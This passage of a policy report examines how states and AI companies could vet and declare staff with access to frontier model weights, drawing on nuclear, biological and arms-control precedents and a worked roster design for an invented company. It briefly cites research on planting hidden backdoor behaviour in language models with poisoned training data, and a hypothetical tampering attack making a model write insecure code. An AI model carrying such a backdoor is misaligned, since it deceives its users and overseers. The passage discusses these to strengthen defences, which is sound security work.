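Splitting responsibility made this worse. Two teams of counterterrorism investigators, in San Diego and Washington, each thought the other was monitoring Hasan's messages, so neither did. A register could create a similar problem if five AI companies each assumed that another had investigated a contractor because the contractor's name was already in the database.

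People are also reluctant to report their colleagues. A survey of energy-sector employees, summarized by Nautilus Institute, found that they were less likely to act if the colleague was senior to them, if they doubted that the report would stay confidential or if the procedure was unclear. The main obstacle was uncertainty about what the behavior meant and what to do about it. A company can give clear instructions and protect people who report, but it is harder to make employees confident that an angry remark at lunch is a sign of danger.

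Studies of past cases can make warning signs look more obvious than they were. Bunn and Sagan cite research on computer sabotage in which 97 percent of the perpetrators had worried their supervisors or coworkers beforehand. That figure covers only people who went on to commit sabotage and doesn't count those who behaved just as oddly but never did any harm. Without that count, nobody can work out how many innocent people a company would investigate for each saboteur it stopped, and the invented example above suggests there could be a great many.

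The warning signs that matter may also change. A 1990 review of crimes in other industries found that money was the main motive for most insiders. But the share of American spies who acted for money alone fell from 74 percent in the 1980s to 7 percent between 1990 and 2007, according to a Defense Department study that Nautilus Institute cites. In the later period, 57 percent acted out of divided loyalties. Credit checks remain useful, but a program that relied on them would have missed many of the later spies.

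Some insider threats come from the people who run security programs. In one database of thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts. Reactor operators reported nine serious drug or alcohol violations by staff of their own fitness-for-duty programs between 1990 and 1997. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched for his own name in an FBI database to see whether anyone was investigating him. The administrators of an access register could do the same, so the organization that runs it should log every search and have someone outside the administrators' team review the log.

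Outsiders can also steal the records. In a breach disclosed in 2015, hackers stole files on about 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, including material from background checks. Such files can reveal debts, illnesses or affairs, which the vetting system had recorded to protect the government from blackmail.

### The case that the programs work

Defenders of reliability programs can fairly object that failures are more visible than successes. If a supervisor suspends a technician for drinking too much and the technician recovers, there is no incident to write about. A potential thief who doesn't apply because of the background check leaves no record either. Bunn and Sagan set out to collect bad examples, so their cases can show how programs fail but not how often.

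Some evidence supports this view. According to the Nautilus Institute, researchers who studied terrorist interest in nuclear facilities concluded that the difficulty of recruiting insiders seems to have deterred terrorists. The institute also says a government insider threat program probably stopped Christopher Hasson, a Coast Guard lieutenant whom prosecutors accused of planning a mass attack. The reactor tests also kept thousands of people who failed them from getting immediate access to a plant.

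The drug test results also give a rough check on whether random testing deters drug use. If it does, the share of workers who fail should have risen after the NRC halved the testing rate in 1994. It did rise at first, from 0.23 percent in 1993 to 0.32 percent in 1996. But it had been higher, 0.37 percent, in 1990, when plants were still testing at the full rate. Over the four years before the change, 0.31 percent of random tests were positive, compared with 0.29 percent over the four years after. Failures among people applying for access also increased in the mid-1990s, so drug use may have been rising for unrelated reasons. These figures neither confirm nor rule out that random testing deters drug use.

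A better test would compare similar sites that introduced the same measure at different times. But serious insider incidents are so rare that such a study might take decades to find a difference. Program managers could learn more quickly from intermediate results, such as how many planted lies a background check catches, how long a name stays on the roster after the person's job ends, and how many colleagues report a warning sign in an exercise. These results would show whether a program was doing what its rules require, but would not prove that it had prevented a theft.

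After a safety accident, a nuclear plant investigates the cause and shares what it learned through industry bodies such as the World Association of Nuclear Operators. In 2014, Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable for security incidents. They proposed that states analyze their own incidents and add as much as secrecy allows to an international collection.

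## What states already tell each other about staff

Governments exchange a lot of information about nuclear sites, biological laboratories and armies, but little of it concerns individual people. None of the main treaties and official forms requires a state to give a rival the list of people it has cleared for sensitive work, so an AI agreement that required one would be new. But states have declared staff numbers and sent each other the names of inspectors, and some NATO allies run reliability programs to an American standard.

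### Buildings, machines and plans

The Additional Protocol is the IAEA's 1997 model for agreements that give its inspectors wider powers. Article 2 lists what a country must declare once such a protocol is in force. The full text is in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The table shows the parts most relevant to staff.

| Subject | What the state reports | Who appears in the entry |
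|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | Projects, aims and locations | The organization doing the work |
| Buildings on nuclear sites | Size and use, with a map | Sometimes a tenant organization |
| Listed manufacturing, such as centrifuge parts | Scale of production | The manufacturer |
| Exports of listed equipment | Item, quantity, destination and date | The manufacturer and the recipient |
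| Plans for the next ten years | New facilities and research | Sometimes the organization responsible |
| Activities near a site, if the IAEA asks | What happens there | The "person or entity" responsible |

The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) includes sample forms for an invented country called Ruritania. Ruritania declares a 1,100-square-meter cafeteria, four security gates and the serial numbers of three exported lasers. It reports that one workshop can make about 200 centrifuges a year and made 20 in the latest period. It never states how many people work in these buildings or who they are.

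Article 2 comes closest to requiring individual names in the phrase "person or entity", which applies when the IAEA suspects that a place outside a declared site is connected with work at the site. The guidelines tell the state to name the organization there and say whether it is private or government-run. Ruritania names a machining company, the state railway and a maker of steel vessels. If a self-employed engineer ran such a place, the state might have to name that engineer, but it would not have to name a company's employees.

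Another clause lets the IAEA and a state agree on extra information about a plant's operations that would make inspections more effective or efficient. The IAEA's examples include crane movements and maintenance schedules. A state could perhaps offer staff data too, such as the number of workers on each shift, but it is not obliged to.

According to IAEA guidelines, the building declarations are meant to stop a state from hiding nuclear work beside a declared plant and using the plant's "manpower, technology, equipment and services". But inspectors look for such work by examining buildings and materials, which are easier to check than staff. They can compare a site map with a satellite image, whereas an engineer can switch projects without leaving any trace outside the building.

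### How the IAEA defines and checks a declaration

An AI agreement would have to separate covered research from everything else, and the IAEA's guidelines offer a test. A state should declare a project if its results would have a direct application that helps develop one of the listed nuclear processes. It would declare measurements of chemical reaction rates made for reprocessing spent fuel, but not similar chemistry done to recover a medical isotope. Two chemists in the same lab could therefore do much the same work, but the state would declare only one of their projects. The same problem would arise if one AI researcher made training more efficient for a frontier model and another did so for a weather model.

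States update most of these declarations by May 15 each year, covering the previous calendar year. A building finished in January might therefore not appear for 16 months. If an update doesn't mention an earlier entry, the IAEA assumes the entry is still valid. This works for buildings, but people who had left would stay on a staff declaration unless the state reported every departure.

The protocol forbids the IAEA to verify all this information "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors may visit selected places to check that nothing undeclared is there, or to resolve a question about whether a declaration is correct and complete. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice, and the state gets a chance to explain any inconsistency before they visit.

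Much of the checking consists of comparing documents. If Ruritania reports that it exported graphite, the IAEA can ask the importing country to confirm the delivery. A similar comparison might work for people. If a researcher left Larkfield for a company abroad, one country's declaration should show a departure and the other's an arrival. Comparing headcounts would not reveal the move, because other people would be joining and leaving too.

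### Inspectors' names go to the host state

The names shared across borders in arms control are mostly those of inspectors. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency tells a state the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each inspector it proposes to send. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts them. The IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectors*, from the agency's early years, sets out nearly the same procedure. Notice of a routine inspection also includes the inspectors' names.

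Under the Additional Protocol, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months, so a state can no longer block someone by not answering. It can still refuse, as Iran did in 2010 when it objected to two inspectors who had recently worked there, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints new head of inspections*.

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, exchanged lists of inspectors directly. START I, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 400 inspectors. Either side could object to a name, according to the United States Department of State's *Inspection Protocol*. Each could change its list only once every 21 days and add no more than 30 inspectors each time, which limited how many new people the host had to vet at once. At that rate, replacing all 400 would have taken about nine months.

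New START, the successor treaty, gave the two sides 25 days from its entry into force to exchange their first lists of inspectors and aircrew, according to Defence iQ's *Arms Control and International Security*. That was 20 days before the deadline for exchanging data on the weapons. If an inspector broke the inspection rules, the host could notify the other side, which had to recall that person and remove their name from the list. The treaty expired in February 2026, and neither side had inspected the other's bases under it since 2020.

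These lists show that rivals can agree on how to exchange names, object to them and keep them current. They are much weaker evidence that a state would name its weapons designers or AI researchers. Inspectors take the job knowing that the other government will learn who they are, and their own government can leave out anyone too sensitive to name.

A state also has no reason to cheat by leaving someone off its list of inspectors, as it might with a personnel declaration, because an inspector who isn't on the list can't inspect.

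### Biodefense staff by number

Biodefense laboratories study dangerous germs to protect people from them, but some of the same skills could help make a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons but has no inspectorate. To reduce suspicion, its members agreed to exchange information through confidence-building measures, which began in 1987. Each state should report on the previous calendar year by April 15, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Confidence Building Measures*.

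Form A covers laboratories and national biodefense programs, and part of it is the nearest precedent for declaring research staff by number. A state fills it in for each facility that devotes a substantial proportion of its resources to the national biodefense program. The staff fields are:

- the total number of personnel
- how many are military and how many are civilian
- how many are scientists, engineers, technicians, and administrative and support staff
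- the scientific disciplines represented among the scientists and engineers
- whether contractors work there and, if so, roughly how many

A breakdown of staff by job can reveal changes that the total would hide. Suppose a laboratory declares 140 people: 62 scientists, 8 engineers, 45 technicians and 25 support staff. The next year it still declares 140, but with 40 scientists and 30 engineers. Another government might ask whether the laboratory had moved from studying germs to building equipment for producing them, though there could be an innocent explanation, such as a new ventilation system.

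Form A does include some names indirectly, because states also list the facility's publicly available papers from the past year, including the authors. The list reveals little, since these names are already public, and it is likely to omit people whose work is secret.

The phrase "substantial proportion" leaves room for disagreement about which facilities to declare. A government could split a program among several university departments, each spending only a small share of its budget on biodefense, and argue that none had to submit a form. AI companies could do something similar by spreading a large training project across subsidiaries.

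### Who files the forms and who checks them

The number of states filing each year rose from a few dozen in the 1990s to roughly 100 in the early 2020s, still only about half of the treaty's members. Members have agreed to file every year, but a state that doesn't faces little more than criticism. The reports that states do file may also be incomplete or inaccurate.

No international body checks the staff numbers. A small UN office in Geneva collects the reports and makes them available to other members, but it does not visit laboratories to count staff. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, a study based on interviews with 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations, attributes the reports' limited value to low participation, doubts about their completeness and accuracy, and a lack of analysis. Many reports are also closed to the public.

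Outside researchers can make up for some of this. BWPP's *BioWeapons Monitor*, a civil-society project, used the official reports as a starting point for its own accounts of countries' activities. A researcher could, for example, compare a laboratory's declared disciplines with its job advertisements. But this depends on governments publishing their reports, which the most secretive governments are the least likely to do.

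South Africa's declarations under the convention did not list an offensive biological program, even after details of its offensive biological research became public. The apartheid government had carried out that research under Project Coast, its chemical and biological warfare program. Other states could learn of the omission from published documents but had no procedure to force a correction.

The forms have changed little since members revised them in 1991, despite major changes in biology. In August 2025, members were still discussing how to improve confidence-building and transparency (CBW Events, *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6*, 2025).

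### Soldiers by unit

European states have also exchanged personnel numbers, with more opportunity to check them. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. In 1992 its members added a political agreement, CFE-1A, in which they capped each country's military personnel in the treaty area and agreed to exchange figures every year. Germany's ceiling was 345,000.

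The ceilings excluded forces whose peacetime job was internal security, so a government could have reduced its declared total by moving soldiers to an interior ministry, even if they kept their weapons and barracks. An AI company could do the same on paper by moving researchers from a "training" department to a "product" department.

Under the Vienna Document, a separate agreement among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, states report each year the location, major equipment and peacetime authorized strength of each brigade or similar formation. Authorized strength is the number of posts, so an entry of 3,000 would be correct even if the brigade had only 2,200 soldiers.

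Other states can send small teams to evaluate this information. They may make one visit a year for every 60 units a country reports, up to 15 visits. The commander briefs the visitors, who can see troops and equipment at their normal base. The visitors have a reasonable chance of noticing that a supposedly full brigade has empty barracks, but much less chance of noticing 40 extra people, and a team of that size could matter a great deal in AI research.

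These exchanges also depend on political relations. Russia stopped taking part in the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, after which NATO members suspended it. The figures already exchanged could not show later changes in their armies.

The European figures and Form A don't work like a nuclear material account. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, the book inventory is the last physical inventory plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. Inspectors compare this with a new physical count, and the NPT Briefing Book text calls any difference "material unaccounted for". Form A, like the PRP's annual report, has no line for arrivals or departures, so nobody can do the same calculation for staff.

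### NATO allies run equivalent programs

In one case, one country's reliability standards apply to other countries' staff. Some NATO allies take part in a Program of Cooperation, under which their forces train to use US nuclear weapons in wartime. Outside analysts generally believe that US bombs are stored in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. The Department of Defense manual for the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) makes a senior Pentagon official responsible for ensuring that participating countries whose personnel have access to the weapons have a national PRP "equivalent to the U.S. PRP."

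The requirement covers allied personnel who have access to the weapons but not to US nuclear command and control systems. For instance, an Italian technician might help load a bomb without seeing the codes needed to use it. Italy would vet the technician under its own program, and the United States would accept the result because it considered the program good enough. The requirement does not mention sending Washington the technician's name.

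Equivalence lets countries with systems as different as Germany's and Japan's keep their own laws and agree only on what their checks must achieve. But equivalence is hard to judge, and the manual's one-sentence requirement doesn't explain how to do it. If one country interviewed every candidate each year and another relied on reports from colleagues, their officials would have to judge whether the results were equally reliable.

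The United States also has unusual leverage over these allies. American units keep custody of the weapons until their release, so Washington could withhold access from an ally whose program fell short. It can also see how allied personnel behave on shared bases.

AI companies and governments could copy this arrangement when one of them controls something the other wants. If the United States let an ally run a copy of a powerful American model, it could require the ally to vet everyone who could reach the weights. It would have no such leverage over a rival that had trained its own model. Even if the rival vetted its staff equally well, that would not show it was keeping an agreement, because a government may trust its most reliable employees to break the rules secretly.

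### A ladder of disclosure

These cases suggest four levels of disclosure, each giving the other state more than the one before.

| Level | What the other state receives | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Program equivalence | An assurance that vetting meets an agreed standard | NATO allies with access to US nuclear weapons |
| Counts | Staff numbers by category or unit | Form A and the European military exchanges |
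| Names held for inspection | A chance to read the list on site, without keeping a copy | None in the agreements described here |
| Names handed over | A copy of the list | Inspectors, and authors of published biodefense papers |

UN inspectors demanded named lists of weapons staff from Iraq, but Iraq was under coercion after a war. Two powerful states negotiating an AI agreement as equals could not force each other to comply in this way.

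Holding staff names for inspectors to read has no direct precedent, but parts of the arrangement do. IAEA inspectors already examine a plant's records of nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview any staff at a facility they inspect, with representatives of the host state present. An AI agreement could combine the two by letting inspectors read a company's roster in a supervised room and then choose whom to interview. Larkfield's government might find that easier to accept than sending 300 names to a foreign capital, though an inspector could still memorize a few names.

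Inspectors would gain a lot from seeing the names. They could check the identities of the people they met, notice when someone disappeared from the list, and look up any colleague an interviewee mentioned.

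## What AI companies and governments do now to vet and list staff

Frontier AI companies have at least the raw material for a roster that an inspector could read, because any system that restricts access to model weights needs a record of who is allowed in. Outsiders know much less about how the companies decide whom to trust. In 2026 the US government began to take an interest in those decisions.

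### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described a system close to a nuclear roster in June 2024. Employees request access to the storage that holds model weights through an internal service called AccessManager. More than one person must approve each request, and the permission expires after a set period unless someone renews it, as certification does under the Energy Department's HRP. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that two people would have to authorize access to its weights.

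Other controls limit what an approved person can do. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on models that companies use internally, cites two from a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic restricts which programs can run and limits how fast data can leave its network. Suppose Larkfield's newest model takes up two terabytes and its network lets out at most 100 gigabytes a day. A thief would need at least 20 days to copy the whole model, which gives the company time to notice. A login left open for a month after someone resigns is therefore far more dangerous than one left open for a day.

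Someone who knew about all these controls could not work out how many people can reach the weights, what checks they passed or how often a company removes anyone. According to the essay, companies are unspecific about how they would secure their riskier models in general. For instance, OpenAI promises in its framework to add safeguards during development for any model that has reached, or is likely to reach, its "Critical" risk level, but by the essay's account the details are vague or missing.

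A roster also has to specify which version of a model it covers. Companies run many versions internally. Some have no safeguards, for use in safety testing, and researchers train others to misbehave so that they can study the results. Anthropic's risk report appears to group all versions of a model under a single name. A staff list organized the same way would put employees who use the ordinary product in the same category as those who work with a version that refuses nothing.

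Some of the people with access don't work for the company. Before Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations helped test its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In April 2026 an unauthorized group reportedly reached Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, through access the company had given to a contractor, a route that a list of Anthropic's employees would not have included.

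### What proposed standards ask about people

In 2024, the research organization RAND published five security levels for AI model weights, ranked by the attackers a company could probably stop. A company at Level 3 could stop criminal gangs and insiders. At Level 4 it could stop most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking organizations, and at Level 5 it could stop most of their top-priority operations. RAND urged developers to give fewer people access to the weights and to set up insider threat programs.

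*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly Level 3, so they should be able to cope with a dishonest employee acting alone. They would find it harder to cope with one whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited, trained and equipped.

RAND's levels are about theft. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that companies and governments have paid too little attention to tampering, such as training a model to write insecure code whenever it works for an American customer. They cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant hidden behavior in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are larger, but the number of documents needed hardly grew with model size. An engineer who chooses training data could therefore do great harm without permission to access the weights.

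Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, insider threat programs and logs that nobody can alter. They also describe a hypothetical attack in which Chinese operatives steal several engineers' logins. Vetting and an up-to-date roster would not help much against this attack, because the logins would belong to authorized staff and the logs would appear to show those staff doing their jobs.

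The Security Level 5 Task Force has proposed a standard that includes monitoring, access controls and graduated vetting, which means deeper checks on people with more dangerous access. Graduated vetting follows the same principle as the IAEA's graded approach.

A standard also needs someone to enforce it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report, studied seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, and compared four approaches for AI:

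| Approach | Who would enforce it | Security achieved, in RAND's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new government institute, under a new law | High |
| Conditions on sales to the government | Federal purchasing officials | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Medium-low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | Low |

Reactor companies work under a mix of the first and third approaches, since they wrote their own manual and the NRC can enforce it. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could open its personnel vetting programs to AI developers, but they list this under voluntary cooperation, the approach they rate lowest for security. In June 2026 the White House made AI companies a very similar offer.

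### The offer of government vetting

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in early June, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and two intelligence chiefs 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and testing companies' defenses.

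The memorandum contains only that phrase on the subject and does not specify which employees the government would check, what criteria it would use, or who would keep the results. The PRP and HRP rules cover these points in detail, over many pages. The Energy Department does have long experience vetting contractors' employees through the HRP. But "assisting" suggests that the company would still make the final decision, as a Canadian reactor operator does after receiving the security service's assessment.

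The memorandum also directed the government's personnel office to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help with national security problems. The reserve would need a different list, one of people available to help the government, many of whom might have no access to any company's weights.

### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, about a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before letting any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards intended for selected organizations. The order applied inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic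 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It objected that the technique had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic complied, but it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer.

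The order depended on nationality, which an access system may not record. A company with a list of each employee's job and projects can't immediately tell which logins to suspend unless it has already linked that list to immigration records. Citizenship alone isn't enough, since US export rules generally don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons.

The order also covered far more people than a list of those who can open the weights would. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes two new features. The department seemed to be treating the model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier rules covered weights or source code, and it counted remote use of the model as an export. An engineer from Toronto who only typed questions into Mythos 5 would have needed a license. At Larkfield, such an order would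 affect every foreign national who uses the newest model, not just those among the 212 people who can open the storage system.

Two weeks later the department partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of June 26 that removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The same day, OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

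The annex was a government access list, but it listed organizations. Once an organization was on it, the department did not require a separate license for each foreign employee. The passages Axios quotes mention safeguards and "diversion risks" but not checks on individuals, so the exemption is poor evidence that anyone had vetted these employees.

The department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. Lutnick confirmed that the two models no longer needed a license, even for foreign staff in the United States, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. But the withdrawal covered only these two models, and the government could send any company a similar letter about its next model.

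### Technology control plans

Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities already manage the risk of unauthorized exports with technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see which technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects these plans to cover management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

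Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that every frontier company with foreign staff who might see controlled information adopt one. The article proposes checks that grow with a person's access:

| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and a search of government restriction lists |
| Use unreleased models, or test them for biological, chemical or hacking dangers | A review of travel, contacts and financial ties abroad |
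| Move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | A more rigorous investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting for the most sensitive jobs |

A company that followed this scheme would have about three rosters. Larkfield would have to put all 212 people who can open its storage system through the most expensive check, which would give it a good reason to ask whether they all need that access.

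The middle check comes from the rules on exporting military technology. Under one of them, nationality alone does not bar someone from access, and in some cases employers can instead look for conduct such as regular travel to certain countries or business ties there. This is fairer than excluding everyone with a particular passport. It is also more practical, because about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

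The usual plan needs one change for AI. An ordinary company can log who opened a controlled file, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. Just Security therefore recommends that companies record what employees ask their internal models and how the models answer. These logs would help an auditor, but they would be extremely sensitive because they would contain much of the company's research.

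Some employees would still need a license. Each application covers one foreign person and includes a resume, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. The Commerce Department receives each person's name and the technology they want to use. These records amount to a small part of an access register, but other employers can't consult them.

These plans fall short as a model for staff rosters because they exist to control exports and can leave out citizens. An American engineer with large gambling debts could have full access to the weights without appearing in the section on foreign staff. The nuclear programs check everyone who does the job, including citizens. Larkfield could extend its plan to all employees, but the export rules would not require it to.

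### California's law on background reports

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background checks. A company that pays an outside firm to ask an applicant's former colleagues about her character must tell her in writing what the inquiry covers, get her written authorization and let her request a copy of the report.

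This protects applicants well when a former boss has lied or the firm has investigated the wrong person, but it causes problems when the company wants to know whether an applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent such checks, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it is about.

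Just Security suggests two ways around this. The government could do the sensitive part of the vetting under NSPM-11 and give the company only a recommendation, or Congress could override the state's procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs. Either would make it harder for an applicant to discover a mistake. If the government confused her with someone of the same name, Larkfield might turn her down without either of them knowing why. California could copy the compromise used by reactor companies, which let workers see their files but may withhold the names of sources.

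### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, signed a voluntary safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published the dates in the table (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

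| Deadline | What each company has committed to do | Possible effect on staff lists |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | More employees may need access to unreleased models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Some outsiders may need access |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | None stated |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | None stated |
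| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | None stated |

These controls apply to models rather than staff. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes text that commits companies to monitor what their models can do in areas like cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A company could meet every deadline without vetting any employees or recording who can access its model weights.

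The auditors might still come across the subject of personnel, because anyone testing whether a company's monitoring works should ask who can switch it off, and the answer would be a short roster. But the companies have not agreed on a deadline for the audits, whereas a reactor company must have its access program audited about every two years. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards, so they could add personnel rules later without a new accord.

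### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI goes further on paper than the accord. It is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but signing is a way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code's security measures include limiting access to a model's weights to people who need it and regularly reviewing those permissions. Companies should also run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably be able to get, access to unreleased weights. Together, these measures come close to requiring a roster. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office on their security measures in general, which falls well short of sending it the names of people with access.

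Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute work for the government, so they must pass at least the government's basic check. The people who test a company's model may therefore have gone through a more standardized check than some of the people who built it. British national security clearance requires an approved sponsor and a post that needs clearance, so a private AI company in London can't simply buy vetting for its researchers.

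China's law on state secrets creates a category of staff that resembles a roster. Employers must vet people before giving them jobs that involve state secrets, and must sort them into three grades. These employees need permission to travel abroad, and some restrictions continue for a period after they leave the job. But the law applies to an AI company only where its staff handle state secrets, and foreigners have no reliable way to learn how many do.

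Chinese AI companies may also single out key employees for their own reasons. In March 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the parent company of the AI developer DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Managers must have decided which employees it was most important to keep, so a short list of DeepSeek's most important staff probably exists.

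## How a company roster could feed an international declaration: a worked design

Most of the parts needed to turn company rosters into an international declaration already exist. The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) sorts jobs by access, reactor companies have a monthly list and a shared register, and the IAEA knows how to check that one period's closing balance follows from the last. Arms control researchers have worked out how a state could commit itself to a secret list of warheads or missile sites without handing it over, and the same method would work for a list of people.

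Suppose several states agree to limit large training runs and to declare the people who could carry them out. Larkfield, a company in one of these states, has 3,000 staff, including contractors. It wants to keep their names from foreign intelligence services, while the other states want evidence that the numbers they receive are true.

### Sorting 3,000 staff

Larkfield classifies its posts before listing people, as the PRP does. A critical post lets someone copy or alter the weights of an unreleased model, or direct a large training run. A limited post gives someone access to the models or the machines they run on, but not enough to do those things alone. The declaration does not cover other staff.

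| Category | What the person can do | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Open the storage system that holds the newest model | 212 |
| Critical | Change a frontier model's training code or data, but not open that system | 31 |
| Critical | Direct large training runs or grant access to others | 17 |
| Limited | Use unreleased models or run small experiments | 450 |
| Limited | Maintain or guard the data centers | 190 |
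| Outside | Other work, such as sales, law and recruitment | 2,100 |

Larkfield therefore has 900 people to declare, 260 of them in critical posts. These numbers are invented, but they are similar to how many people real companies credit on their models. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 85 of them core, and 222 core contributors to Meta's Llama 3.

If Larkfield copied its list of storage permissions, it would miss the 31 engineers in the second row, who could tamper with a model without opening its weights.

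Data center technicians are harder to classify. If a technician is allowed to remove a storage drive alone, that person could take the weights home, so Larkfield should count the post as critical. If technicians always work in pairs, Larkfield can leave them in the limited category. Two companies with identical staff could therefore honestly declare different totals if only one of them requires technicians to work in pairs.

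### A roster that opens doors

The first layer of the design is a roster that names the 900 people and stays at Larkfield. Each entry gives the person's name, post and category, the date their access began, and the manager who approved it. That manager must re-approve the entry every month, as reactor managers do for vital areas, or the person's access ends. At two minutes an entry, this would take Larkfield's managers about 30 hours a month in total.

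Larkfield's login system uses this roster directly, so an engineer who isn't on it can't do the job. This makes the roster a better source for a declaration than a list the company draws up specially for foreigners.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) makes a similar argument about the inventories the United States and Russia keep of their own warheads. A state that falsified its working inventory might lose track of a weapon. If it kept a second, false inventory for the other side, satellites or intercepted messages might expose differences between the two. Larkfield could likewise set up a second login system for people it wanted to hide, but it would have to run both systems and keep everyone involved quiet.

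### A national authority that can link people

The second layer is a national authority that audits the rosters. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have each government create or empower a similar domestic agency, which would keep in touch with researchers who work near restricted topics and penalize anyone who breaks the rules.

The authority in Larkfield's country also runs an access register. The authority gives each person one number for use at every company, so it can follow people who change companies and avoid counting anyone twice. If five companies' lists had 1,420 entries in total for people in critical posts, but 37 contractors each appeared on two lists, the authority would declare 1,383 people.

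Once a year, the authority compares each roster with the company's payroll, door records and login records. If Larkfield pays someone to train models and that person isn't on the roster, the company has to explain why.

The authority can catch a company that hides people from its own government, but it can't protect against a government that takes part in the deception, which is what other states would worry about most. The register could also harm the people in it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government with a list of everyone who can train a frontier model could more easily punish one of them for criticizing the government.

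Scher's catalog of 28 ways to verify research limits includes a cheap addition to the audit. Several independent employees, for example five from different divisions, would regularly sign a statement that their company is not doing or planning any restricted research. The precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which the heads of American companies certify financial reports and face criminal penalties for false statements. Larkfield's five signers could also certify that the roster is complete. Scher concedes that these statements would not work against a highly competent adversary, but a company that cheated would need five employees willing to risk prison for signing a false statement.

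### What the international body receives

The third layer is an international body that receives counts, changes and the reasons for them. Every quarter, the authority sends it a declaration for each company. This is Larkfield's for the first quarter of 2028:

| | Critical | Limited |
|---|---|---|
| On the roster on January 1 | 254 | 652 |
| Hired | +8 | +27 |
| Moved in from another post at Larkfield | +11 | +14 |
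| Left Larkfield | −7 | −25 |
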